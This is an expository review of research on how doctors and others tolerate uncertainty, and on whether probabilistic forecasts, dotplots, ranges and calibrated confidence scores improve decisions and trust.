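Among doctors of similar age and experience, those who scored ten points higher for anxiety ordered about 15 per cent fewer tests and referrals, the opposite of what we would expect if inexperienced doctors ordered more tests because they were anxious. Older doctors also ordered fewer, but years of practice made no clear difference once the researchers had adjusted for age. That last result means little, because the two groups had average ages of 31 and 55, so age and experience were almost impossible to separate.

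The number of tests also doesn't show who decided well. A breathless 69-year-old man with a fast pulse needs prompt tests, and a doctor who ordered very few might have missed the clot.

### Why do the results conflict?

Begin and colleagues suggest that doctors intolerant of uncertainty may have ordered fewer tests because of premature closure, settling on a diagnosis too early. A doctor who dislikes doubt can end it by becoming sure of a diagnosis, and then sees no reason to test.

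This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The Boston researchers did not know how many diagnoses were wrong or which tests patients needed. If intolerant doctors had missed many illnesses, more of their patients might have ended up in an emergency department, but the adjusted odds of this were only slightly higher (1.08, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.22). If intolerant people settle early, they should also feel more confident in their diagnoses. *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* (Brun, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 127 physiotherapists, mostly in France, who assessed three virtual patients with back pain. Confidence was not reliably related to intolerance in any of the three cases.

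Differences between patients are at least as likely to explain the Boston result. Virtual patients avoid this problem because every doctor sees the same person. But they also leave out impatient relatives, full waiting rooms and the threat of a lawsuit, pressures that may lead doctors who are uneasy with uncertainty to order another test.

Tolerance may also matter more for some decisions than for others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Does diagnostic uncertainty increase antibiotic prescribing in primary care?*, linked questionnaires from 327 doctors in the Chinese province of Hubei to 207,804 prescriptions for three illnesses. Guidelines advise against antibiotics for upper respiratory infections such as colds, recommend them for pneumonia, and leave more to the doctor's judgement for tonsillitis. Tolerance was clearly related to prescribing only for tonsillitis, where doctors who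 were less tolerant of uncertainty prescribed more antibiotics.

But that link was strongest when doctors thought their patients tolerated uncertainty well, and it reversed when they thought patients tolerated it badly. Wang and colleagues suggest that doctors may send such patients to a specialist instead.

These results are weak evidence that tolerance matters where guidelines leave a choice. The doctors prescribed antibiotics for about 62 per cent of upper respiratory infections, so the guidelines evidently had not removed the choice there. The tonsillitis result also comes from only 53 of the doctors.

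The table sets the six studies side by side.

| Study | Decision | What less tolerant people did | Adjusted for years of experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Tests for real patients | Ordered fewer of four blood tests; no clear difference in three other tests | No |
| Budworth and colleagues | Tests, treatment and costs for real patients | No clear difference | Yes |
| Lawton and colleagues | Plans for written cases | Preferred more cautious plans | Yes |
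| Lorenzo and colleagues | Tests and referrals for a virtual patient | More anxious doctors ordered slightly fewer | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Antibiotics for real patients | Prescribed more for tonsillitis only | Only age and professional rank |
| Brun and colleagues | Test results requested for virtual patients | No clear difference | Yes |

The studies also measured different things under similar names. The Boston survey used one statement about unease, Budworth and colleagues used 34 statements about thoughts, feelings and behaviour, and the adjusted French result concerns anxiety at the time of the test. As the German specialty study showed, scales of tolerance often agree poorly. Random error in a short scale usually weakens a relationship rather than reversing it, so it probably can't explain why the Boston doctors ordered fewer tests. But unease and inability to act could have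 opposite effects on testing, and a study that measures only one would miss this.

Small samples explain some of the rest. Even the Boston study is smaller than its patient count suggests, because tolerance is a trait of the doctor and the study had only 217 doctors. Together, these studies give no good reason to assume that doctors who are less tolerant of uncertainty order more tests. They also don't show that making doctors more tolerant would save money.

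### Tolerance and burnout

Tolerance is much more consistently related to how doctors feel. In the English emergency departments, more tolerant doctors reported more resilience (a correlation of .56, with an interval from .30 to .74) and more well-being at work (.43). Doctors who reported no burnout scored about one point higher for tolerance than those with moderate or high burnout, but there were only five of them.

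Other studies also link burnout to doctors' worry about uncertainty and bad outcomes. *Tolerance of ambiguity and psychological well-being in medical training* (Hancock and Mattick, 2020) includes an American survey of 193 emergency physicians, in which those with high burnout had 7.7 times the odds of being very worried about bad outcomes. *Exploring burnout and uncertainty in healthcare professionals* (Zybarth, Inhestern and Bergelt, 2025) reports a survey of 128 German doctors, in which those more anxious about uncertainty felt more exhausted and more detached from their work.

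They also found that doctors who were more reluctant to tell patients about uncertainty were slightly less exhausted, after adjustment for anxiety and other factors. This complicates the idea that doctors should always share their doubts. Whatever its effect on patients, keeping quiet may spare doctors some difficult conversations.

Young doctors show a similar pattern. *Greater tolerance of uncertainty facilitates thriving in doctors entering postgraduate training* surveyed 66 people starting their first medical jobs in Britain. Those with more tolerance reported less stress (a correlation of −.40) and scored higher for "thriving", a combination of well-being and their own view of their career success (.43). The researchers questioned each doctor only once and did not try to change anyone's tolerance, so the study cannot show that tolerance "facilitates" thriving, as the title claims.

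General anxiety, which overlaps with intolerance of uncertainty, may explain some of these relationships. Exhaustion could also make uncertainty harder to bear. In a 2018 review, also called *Tolerance of uncertainty*, Tania Strout and colleagues found that emotional well-being was the outcome most consistently related to tolerance, but they warned that the studies were too weak to support strong conclusions about the effects of tolerance.

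### When experience helps

Years of practice do not automatically improve decisions. Brun and colleagues found that a physiotherapist's experience did not predict whether they chose a suitable treatment for any of three patients with back pain. The physiotherapists' confidence was a good guide to whether the treatment was suitable only when the case was easy.

| Case | Chose the strategy experts preferred | Average confidence (0–100) | Correlation between confidence and quality of choice |
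|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87% | 76 | .41 |
| Medium | 46% | 62 | −.31 |
| Difficult | 29% | 63 | −.39 |

In the difficult case, the patient's back pain came from cancer that had spread to the spine. The most confident physiotherapists tended to make the worst choices in this case, probably because some were sure they recognised ordinary back pain. Recognition works well for common problems but can fail when a rare illness looks like one.

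Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 professional commentators and advisers to put probabilities on political and economic events, then compared their forecasts with what happened. Specialists forecasting in their own field were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields, and simple statistical rules were more accurate than both. The least accurate experts tended to explain everything with one big idea and were also more confident. Knowing more seems to have helped them justify what they already believed.

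Experts learn most from experience when they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain knows the result the next day, and after many such forecasts can see whether it rained about 30 per cent of the time. Budworth and colleagues point out that emergency doctors seldom hear what happened to the people they sent home. Lorenzo and colleagues make a similar point about doctors who fill in at one practice after another. These doctors made up 12 of the 20 less experienced doctors in their study and only two of the others, so some of what looks like an effect of inexperience may come from a lack of feedback.

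Military experience helped in a different way. The more experienced naval officers were readier to wait before firing because they knew how the enemy had behaved in the past, though their patience may look like greater tolerance of uncertainty. Long service does not prevent decision inertia, as the emergency commanders' accounts showed.

Insurers are experts in risk, yet they too dislike unknown probabilities. In surveys by Robin Hogarth, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, actuaries and underwriters wanted higher premiums when the probability of a loss was uncertain, even if the best estimate of that probability was the same. An insurer can have a good reason for this preference, although with Ellsberg's urns it would look like ambiguity aversion.

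Suppose a company insures 10,000 houses, each with a 2 per cent chance of a claim this year. If the chance is known and the claims are independent, the company expects 200 claims, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

The company will rarely get more than 230 claims. Now suppose each house's chance of a claim is equally likely to be 1 or 3 per cent. The company still expects 200 claims on average, but it will get either about 100 or about 300. Selling more policies doesn't solve this, because the estimate is wrong for every house at once. A higher premium can pay for the reserves the company needs in case the chance is 3 per cent.

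### Can people learn to tolerate uncertainty?

Experience may not reliably increase tolerance of uncertainty. *Epistemic cognition in medical education*, a 2017 review, reports that older studies mostly found no significant differences between medical students in different years, or between students and physicians. In one study, however, first-year trainees in family medicine were less tolerant than those in their second and third years. Exposure to uncertainty may not be enough to increase tolerance either. The German doctors who spent more time on rare diseases, where treatment and prognosis are often unclear, were about as anxious about uncertainty as their colleagues.

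Tolerance scores may also miss what people learn. In *‘I was a bit hasty … I was a young resident!’* (2026), doctors in specialist training described developing a wider range of responses to uncertainty and getting better at combining them. That is progress even if an uncertain diagnosis still makes them uneasy. According to the study, research using tolerance scales has produced mixed findings on whether trainees improve.

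There is little good evidence on courses that aim to increase tolerance of uncertainty. *Digital Mindfulness Training for Burnout Reduction in Physicians* (Antico and Brewer, 2025) tested seven recorded lessons of about 15 minutes each. One lesson explained why the brain dislikes uncertainty and how this leads to anxiety. In one pilot study, 27 physicians listened to the lessons as a podcast, and in another, 29 physicians and nurse practitioners used an app. Intolerance of uncertainty fell in both groups and was still lower a month later.

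Neither pilot had a control group. The participants had volunteered for a course on burnout, and people often do so when they feel at their worst, so some would probably have improved anyway. The researchers also did not measure whether the participants treated patients differently afterwards.

*First-year residents’ experiences of uncertainty in rural and urban emergency departments* (2026) cites research in favour of simulation and problem-based learning, in which students work through realistic cases. It also recommends support from senior colleagues and workplaces where new doctors feel safe asking for help. Such help could reduce stress without changing anyone's tolerance, because a new doctor who can ring a consultant has less uncertainty to tolerate.

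Two controlled studies described earlier, the advice-writing experiment and the naval officers' course in questioning assumptions, showed that brief instruction can change how people feel or think about uncertainty. The strongest results come from forecasting tournaments that Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues began in 2011. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in reasoning with probabilities, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before. The course did not try to make them more comfortable with uncertainty. Over the following year, the trained forecasters were roughly 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than the untrained ones.

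## Do people decide better when a forecast shows its uncertainty?

People usually receive forecasts as point forecasts, which give a single value, such as an overnight low of 1 degree. To test whether showing the uncertainty helps, researchers give two groups the same decision and compare how well they choose. One group sees only the point forecast, and the other also sees a probability (a 31 per cent chance of a freeze) or a range (between −3 and 5 degrees).

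### Salting roads in the laboratory

In *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*, Roulston, Bolton and colleagues had volunteers act as managers of a road maintenance company and decide each night whether to salt the roads. Volunteers who saw the chance of a freeze, or the typical size of the forecast error, made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature forecast.

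In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked whether showing a forecast's uncertainty still helps people decide when forecasts are often wrong. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), which Joslyn supervised, describes three experiments on the question in detail.

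In the first, 304 students each made 120 decisions. The costs matched the highways manager's ($1,000 to salt and $6,000 for an untreated freeze, in play money), so the action threshold was again 1/6. Students received $1 in cash for every $1,000 they had left above $24,000, the amount they would have left if they salted every night. Everyone saw the forecast low temperature. One group also saw the chance of a freeze as a percentage, and another as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A third group also got a computer's advice on whether to salt, based on the threshold, and a control group saw only the forecast low.

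The forecasts missed by an average of 3.3°F on half the nights and 6.5°F on the other half. Some students saw the more accurate forecasts first, and others saw them second. The table shows how much more each group's decisions cost per night, on average, than the best possible decisions. LeClerc calculated these costs from the probabilities, so luck does not affect them.

| What students saw | Accurate first: accurate nights | Accurate first: inaccurate nights | Inaccurate first: accurate nights | Inaccurate first: inaccurate nights |
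|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | $165 | $452 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | $165 | $400 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | $169 | $382 |
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | $179 | $453 |

Among students who began with accurate forecasts, those who saw a percentage or a frequency made better decisions than the control group, and their decisions deteriorated less when the forecasts got worse. They also trusted the forecasts more, with average ratings of 2.6 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.1 in the control group. Trust fell in every group during the half with inaccurate forecasts.

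Among students who began with inaccurate forecasts, the kind of forecast made no reliable difference to decisions or trust. The bad early forecasts seem to have cancelled the benefit of showing uncertainty, and the students did not recover when the forecasts improved. LeClerc's main results come from the other 150 of the 284 students in the analysis.

The probabilities helped students use the forecasts better, but every group in the table still did worse, on average, than if it had ignored the forecasts and salted every night. On the accurate nights, salting every night cost $1,000, only $76 more than the $924 average for the best possible decisions. On the inaccurate nights, the chance of a freeze was always at least 26 per cent, so salting every night was the best policy.

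### Knowing the probability but not the threshold

The students' errors suggest that seeing the percentage mainly made them salt less when the chance of a freeze was low. When the chance was between 10 and 16 per cent, students who saw percentages salted unnecessarily 10 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent in the control group. But when it was between 17 and 23 per cent and they should have salted, they failed to do so 65 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent in the control group.

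A probability is of little use to people who don't know what level should make them act. LeClerc asked the students afterwards how they had decided. Some who had seen percentages reported a cut-off for acting, which averaged 31 per cent, nearly twice the correct figure. Of the 155 students who saw percentages or frequencies, only two described comparing the cost of salt with the penalty.

Students who got only a temperature forecast and the computer's advice did no better than the control group, even though the advice applied the right threshold for them. LeClerc suspected that they distrusted the advice because it was unexplained, and ran a second experiment to test this. One group read how the threshold was calculated, and another read why following the advice would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation reliably lowered costs or raised trust.

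A third experiment combined advice with probabilities. The average expected cost was $1,034 a night for students who saw advice and a percentage, $1,054 for those who saw advice and a frequency, and $1,121 for those who saw only a temperature. No group saw probabilities without advice, so the experiment cannot support LeClerc's conclusion that the combination keeps the benefits of both. Even with both, students failed to salt in more than half of the cases just above the threshold.

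Students in the control group evidently expected forecasts to be imperfect, since the most common temperature cut-off they reported was 34°F, two degrees above freezing. The forecast temperature also correlated strongly with the chance of a freeze on these nights (about −.9), so a control student with the right cut-off could have done nearly as well as one who saw percentages. The percentages helped mostly because students didn't have to convert a temperature into a risk themselves.

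These experiments used undergraduates, but other people can learn from probabilities too. LeClerc describes a 2001 study by Anthony Patt in which Zimbabwean farmers with little or no formal education in mathematics chose between maize and millet, then spun a wheel marked with the chances of a wet or dry year. Their choices improved over several rounds. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016) examined whether everyone benefits equally.

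### Catching a bus by counting dots

A forecast that gives a single probability, such as the chance of a temperature below zero, doesn't help someone who needs a different one, such as the chance of a temperature below −2. A chart of all the possible outcomes shows both, but people find it hard to judge the areas under a curve. A quantile dotplot replaces the area with dots that they can count.

To draw one with 20 dots for the earlier forecast, a low of 1 degree with a standard deviation of 2:

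1. Divide the possible temperatures into 20 groups, from coldest to warmest, each with a 5 per cent chance.
2. Put a dot at the middle of each group, meaning the temperature that splits its 5 per cent chance in half. The first seven dots fall at about −2.9, −1.9, −1.3, −0.9, −0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 degrees.
3. Stack dots that fall close together, so that the pile is highest where the temperature is most likely to be.

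Six of the 20 dots lie below zero, so the chance of a temperature below zero is about 30 per cent (the exact figure is 31). A highways manager with a threshold of 1/6 could salt whenever at least four dots were below zero.

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested whether such charts help people catch buses. They recruited 408 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant used a version of a real transit app, with predictions modelled on Seattle bus data, to make up to 40 decisions about when to arrive at a stop. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for each minute watching television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the stop. The coins were converted to a cash bonus. After each decision, participants found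 out whether they had caught the bus.

Each person saw one of ten displays. The control display showed only the most likely arrival time. Others added a range, a smooth curve, a dotplot with 20 or 50 dots, or a sentence giving, for example, an 85 per cent chance that the bus would come at a certain time or later. Another display plotted the chance of still catching the bus against when the person reached the stop.

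Fernandes and colleagues scored each decision by its expected payoff as a percentage of the best possible one. Decisions made with the 50-dot display averaged 97 per cent, 5 percentage points higher than with the control display (interval 2 to 8). They were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, 4 points lower than with the control. The plot of the chance of catching the bus did nearly as well, although earlier researchers had thought such plots would confuse the public.

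The size of the five-point gain depends on how many coins people would have earned anyway, because coins for watching television raise even the score of someone who times the bus badly. A better measure is how much people lost by choosing imperfectly, which fell by more than half, from about 8 per cent of the best payoff to about 3 per cent.

By the last decision, people who read a sentence giving a 99 or 60 per cent probability did nearly as well as those who saw 20 dots, but those whose sentence gave an 85 per cent probability learned little and ended up close to the control group. Fernandes and colleagues think a sentence works less well because it gives only one point on the curve, which may not be the one the decision depends on. A rider going to an important meeting might want to be 99 per cent sure of catching the bus, while one meeting friends for lunch might accept 85, and both can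 find the probability they need on a chart.

### Looking at the gap and missing the spread

People can see the spread of a forecast and still not use it. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) studied this in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, using an imaginary sports team. Participants saw two forecasts of the team's points, one with a new player and one without, and decided whether to buy the player.

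The player cost $1 million in play money and an award was worth $3.17 million. Without the player, the team had a 50 per cent chance of the award. Buying therefore paid only if the player raised that chance by more than

1/3.17 = 0.32

that is, to about 82 per cent. In the charts, this meant that the team would score more with the player than without at least 74 times out of 100. Participants also estimated that number on each trial.

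Each of the 622 people in the analysis saw ranges, smooth curves, 20-dot plots or an animation that showed possible scores one after another. For half the trials, the charts also had a line marking each average. People underestimated the player's effect with every display:

| Display, without lines for the averages | Average error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Dotplot | 8.6 percentage points |
| Smooth curve | 12.4 |
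| Animation | 14.0 |
| Range | 14.8 |

Kale and colleagues also asked people how they had used the charts. Of the 442 who gave informative answers, 275 (62 per cent) said they judged how far apart the two forecasts were, without mentioning the spread. Of those 275, 126 said they compared the averages. People may use information that they don't mention, so fewer than 62 per cent may have ignored the spread. But people's choices were consistent with judging by distance. All the charts used the same scale, so a player with a given chance of improving the team appeared further to the right when the spread was wide, and people bought too readily in those cases.

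When the spreads were wide, people were already willing to buy when the chance of the award was 9.5 percentage points below the correct level. Marking the averages with lines added about 2 points to that bias and had an even smaller effect on people's estimates. Drawing a bold line through the most likely value therefore does little harm, but most readers may be looking at little else anyway.

A manager who looks only at how far the forecast is from zero can make the wrong decision about salting the road. Suppose the forecast low is 1 degree on two nights, with a standard deviation of 1 degree on the first and 4 on the second. The chance of a freeze is 16 per cent on the first night, just below the threshold for salting, and 40 per cent on the second. This manager would treat both nights the same, but should salt only on the second.

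The dotplots led to the most accurate estimates, but other charts led to the least biased decisions. With wide spreads, plain ranges and curves without lines did best, although ranges had been among the weaker displays in the bus experiment. The chart that people read most accurately need not lead to the best decisions, because a misreading changes a decision only if it moves the reader's estimate across the threshold for acting. If the threshold for salting roads is between 10 and 20 per cent, a highways manager who reads a 60 per cent chance of a freeze as 40 will still salt, but one who reads 20 per cent as 10 will not, even though the second error is half the size.

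### When a range looks like a certainty

Some readers mistake a range that expresses uncertainty for a definite prediction of something else. Psychologists call this a deterministic construal error. Fernandes and colleagues mention an example from weather forecasting, where readers see a range for the day's highest temperature and take the lower end for the day's lowest temperature.

In the winter road example, the forecaster might report that the overnight low will be between −3 and 5 degrees. A duty officer who reads this as a low of −3 tonight and a high of 5 tomorrow will be certain of a freeze. The manager should salt anyway, so the mistake doesn't change the right action there. But the same mistake would lead the builder with fresh concrete, who should pay for protection only if the chance of a freeze is above 70 per cent, to waste 700.

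A reader who misses the uncertainty in a forecast acts as if there were none, so the result is the same as suppression. It doesn't quite fit Lipshitz and Strauss's definition, though, because the reader never had a doubt to suppress. That may also make the error harder to correct. Someone who ignores a known doubt can respond when a colleague raises it, but this reader believes that the forecast supports them. The forecaster, having shown the range, may assume that the reader has taken the uncertainty into account.

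Readers who look only at the gap between averages also ignore the uncertainty in a chart, so showing it does not guarantee that anyone will acknowledge it. A designer can check whether readers do by asking a few of them what the ends of the range mean and what they would do if the range were twice as wide.

Percentages can also be misread. LeClerc notes that a 30 per cent chance of rain could be taken to mean rain for 30 per cent of the day, over 30 per cent of the area, or, as intended, on 30 per cent of days like tomorrow. Wording the forecast as "30 out of 100 days like this" removes that confusion, although students in the salting experiments did about equally well with either wording.

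### Words or numbers?

Forecasters who worry that numbers will confuse people often use words instead, but people differ widely over what the words mean. In research that LeClerc cites, "probable" could mean anything from about 50 to 95 per cent, and "possible" could mean almost any probability.

How much this matters depends on the decision. If a freeze is "probable", the highways manager should salt the roads, because people take the word to mean anything from 50 to 95 per cent, and all of that range is above the manager's threshold of 1/6. The builder's threshold of 70 per cent falls inside the range, so two builders with the same costs and the same forecast could act differently depending on how they read the word. Neither the manager nor the builder could decide what to do from a forecast that a freeze is "possible".

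The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, tries to prevent misunderstanding by defining its probability terms. "Very likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 90 per cent. But a definition in another part of a report helps only readers who look it up and then set aside what the word normally means to them. David Budescu and colleagues tested putting the numbers next to the words and, according to LeClerc, found that people understood climate risks better this way than with words alone.

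People generally prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them as words, which the psychologists Ido Erev and Brent Cohen called the preference paradox in 1990. A manager wants a figure to compare with a threshold, while a forecaster who isn't sure whether the chance is 25 or 35 per cent may feel that "a fair chance" is more honest. Words are also safer for the forecaster, because it is hard to show afterwards that "a fair chance" was wrong. But they leave the manager to guess the number. A rough range such as "25 to 35 per cent" would suit both better, and any figure in it would lead the manager to the same action.

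People can still misjudge risks given as numbers. LeClerc describes a study in which people rated a cancer that "kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people" as riskier than one that "kills 24.14 out of 100", although the second is nearly twice as deadly. In another, clinicians thought a psychiatric patient more likely to be violent when they read that 10 out of 100 such patients would be violent than when they read that the patient had a 10 per cent chance of being violent. These findings are a good reason to keep the format and denominator the same when people have to compare risks. The case for going back to words is weaker, because words leave the reader to guess how large each risk is and how the risks compare.

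### What would be a fair test?

Researchers have often studied how to display uncertainty, but their findings often conflict. In *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation*, Mason, Cook and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this conflict to tests that do not match the studies' stated aims. In most studies, people read a value off a chart, such as an average or a probability. The results are often predictable. For example, people read a probability more accurately when it is written as text than when they have to work it out from a graphic.

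Other studies measure trust or confidence, but readers should become less confident in an estimate when a chart shows that it is unreliable. A researcher who counts higher confidence as success would then recommend leaving the uncertainty out.

Mason and colleagues propose instead that a good display should make well-supported patterns easy to see and hide patterns that could be noise. This would help a reader who wants to know whether a trend is real, but it would fail the highways manager if it hid a 20 per cent chance of ice, which is enough to justify salting. Mason and colleagues accept that charts of risks are useful, but think designing them is an ordinary charting problem.

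For someone with a decision to make, the natural test is how well they decide, and researchers have seldom used it. Oral, Chawla and colleagues (2023), in *From Information to Choice*, cite a survey that found that visualisation tools had not been evaluated on how well they supported decisions. Such a test needs a known best choice. Kale (2025), in *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid*, adds the display to the formula for the expected utility of an action *a*:

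Σ *u*(*ω*, *a*) × *π*(*ω* | *s*)

Here *ω* is a possible state of the world, such as a freeze, *s* is the display, *π* is the probability that the reader takes from it, and *u* is how good or bad each action would be in each state. The display can improve only *π*. Unless researchers specify *u*, they cannot say which choice was best, or whether a decision that looks bad came from misreading the display or from valuing the outcomes differently.

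Participants also need a reason to care about the payoffs. The salting, bus and sports experiments all paid people according to their choices, and Fernandes and colleagues based their coin values on a survey of ten regular bus riders. But payment does not guarantee that people take the stakes seriously. Kale and colleagues changed the payoffs in pilot studies and found that this made little difference to how well the displays worked. They suspected that online workers do not respond to such changes.

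The baseline matters as much as the incentives. Beating a group with a point forecast shows that a display is better than current practice, but two other comparisons are also useful:

- **The best choice without any forecast.** In LeClerc's first experiment this was to salt every night, which would have beaten every group.
- **The best choice with the point forecast alone.** If a simple cut-off, such as salting below 35 degrees Fahrenheit, does nearly as well as the full probabilities, a forecaster could teach the cut-off instead of redesigning the forecast.

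Researchers should also change only one feature of a chart at a time. Mason and colleagues criticise an experiment that compared static bar charts with animated ones. The charts also differed in the statistic they showed and the shapes that represented it, so nobody could tell which difference had helped.

The results of even a fair test apply mainly to decisions like the one it used. Kale points out that the bus experiment involved one person, one choice and one set of payoffs. When city residents vote on projects, or school district officials pass evidence down to head teachers, the people involved may want different outcomes. A dotplot might be just as easy to read in these settings, but someone could choose it, or leave it out, to persuade the others.

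## How do people respond to advice that admits doubt?

Many advisers fear that admitting any doubt will make people stop listening. Some chart makers in Hullman's survey left uncertainty out so that their data would not seem questionable. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty "is not what people and organizations want". Experiments give this fear some support, but mostly when advisers express doubt vaguely.

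### Ranges and vague warnings

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, participants read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people. One group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and another read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants rated their trust in the number and in the report's writers from 1 to 7. The averages below cover all three topics.

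| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments, the verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. A range lowered them by only 0.15 and 0.03.

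The verbal statement may have done more damage because it let readers imagine a large error. The unemployment range extended only about 5 per cent either side of the estimate, while "somewhat higher or lower" sets no limit. But readers paid little attention to the width of a range. In the second experiment, halving or doubling it made no reliable difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. In the third, some readers saw an article saying that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. They trusted the figure about as much as readers who saw no range. Perhaps they should have trusted it less, since unemployment might hardly have changed.

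Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust either, but readers did not notice any extra uncertainty.

In the field test, BBC News readers saw one of three versions of an article on unemployment. The article said the rate had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (by 0.19 standard deviations) but did not reliably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. However, no version included the explicit verbal statement of uncertainty that had reduced trust the most in the online experiments.

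In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17 per cent of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent lowered ratings of the number's trustworthiness by 0.15 points out of 7, and adding a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered them by 0.26. Only the verbal statement reliably lowered ratings of the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study, in Britain, forecasts of deaths produced much the same pattern as current figures, except that neither format affected ratings of the source.

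A small average effect can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in earlier studies of health risks, between 25 and 49 per cent of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 per cent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Admitting doubt can also limit the loss of trust in an adviser whose estimate later proves wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which people learned that COVID-19 vaccines were less effective than a government representative had said. Their trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less if the original message had conveyed uncertainty. Most studies measure trust immediately after the message, so they miss this benefit.

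### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated doubt about an event from doubt expressed by the adviser. In 11 studies, 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events, mostly sports games. Some advisers made a definite prediction, such as "The Chicago Cubs will win this game", while others gave the Cubs a 57 per cent chance of winning. The researchers also varied whether the adviser began with "I am not sure, but".

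Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure. But they rated advice that gave a probability or a range at least as highly as a flat prediction, though they rated advice that used the word "probably" lower. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post about the research, reports that about 83 per cent of people chose an adviser who gave an approximate probability over one who made a flat prediction.

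A forecaster with a good record can confidently say "There is a 30 per cent chance of a freeze", which describes the weather, whereas "I'm not sure, but I think it will stay mild" describes the forecaster's state of mind. Both statements could come from the same evidence, but only the first gives the highways manager a number to act on, and the second may also make the manager less willing to listen.

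An adviser's own doubt can still be relevant. If the forecaster is guessing because the road sensor has failed, further checks may change the estimate enough to change the decision. The forecaster could say that the chance is somewhere between 10 and 50 per cent because the sensor is down, so that the manager knows how large the doubt is and what might reduce it.

People's preference for uncertain advice probably depends on the subject. Sports fans know that a team with a 57 per cent chance of winning often loses, so an unqualified prediction that it will win may look foolish. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was very certain. *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) found that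 confident advice was more convincing when it described the event as certain than when it described the speaker as certain.

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) measured whether people followed advice, rather than whether they liked the adviser, in 12 studies with 17,615 people. In most of them, participants made a prediction, saw the best guess of an adviser or a statistical model, and chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advice for a possible cash bonus. Some participants also saw a range, such as a 75 per cent chance that two American football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. In the sports studies, adding a range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advice.

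The ranges did not reduce the advisers' influence, but they did not help people recognise bad advice either. In one study, the researchers made some forecasts of baseball hits worse by adding or subtracting a random number between 5 and 8. Participants' own predictions were better than these forecasts, so following the advice tended to reduce their winnings. The effect of adding a range did not depend on whether the advice was good or bad.

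### Confidence scores and lists of answers

Software that makes recommendations can express doubt with a confidence score, such as a 70 per cent chance that its diagnosis is right. The scores are calibrated if about 70 per cent of the diagnoses given a score of 70 per cent turn out to be right, and likewise for other scores.

Researchers often measure miscalibration by grouping cases with similar scores, finding the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging the gaps according to group size. Suppose a system gives 100 scans a score of 90 per cent but is right about only 70 of them, and gives another 100 scans a score of 60 per cent and is right about 60. Its expected calibration error is

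½ × |0.90 − 0.70| + ½ × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

To be useful, scores must discriminate as well as be calibrated, which means that right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. If a system reads 70 per cent of scans correctly and gives every scan a score of 70 per cent, it is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor cannot tell from the scores which scans to check.

Another approach is a prediction set, a list of answers that contains the right one at a stated rate. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a system that narrows a diagnosis to disease B or disease D at a 95 per cent confidence level. A common method, conformal prediction, works roughly like this:

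1. Take past cases that the system did not learn from, and score how well the correct answer fits each one.
2. Find a cut-off that about 95 per cent of these correct answers pass.
3. For each new case, list every answer that passes the cut-off.

Raising the rate from 95 to 99 per cent makes the lists longer. The rate is also an average over patients, so the lists could miss a rare disease much more often than 5 per cent of the time.

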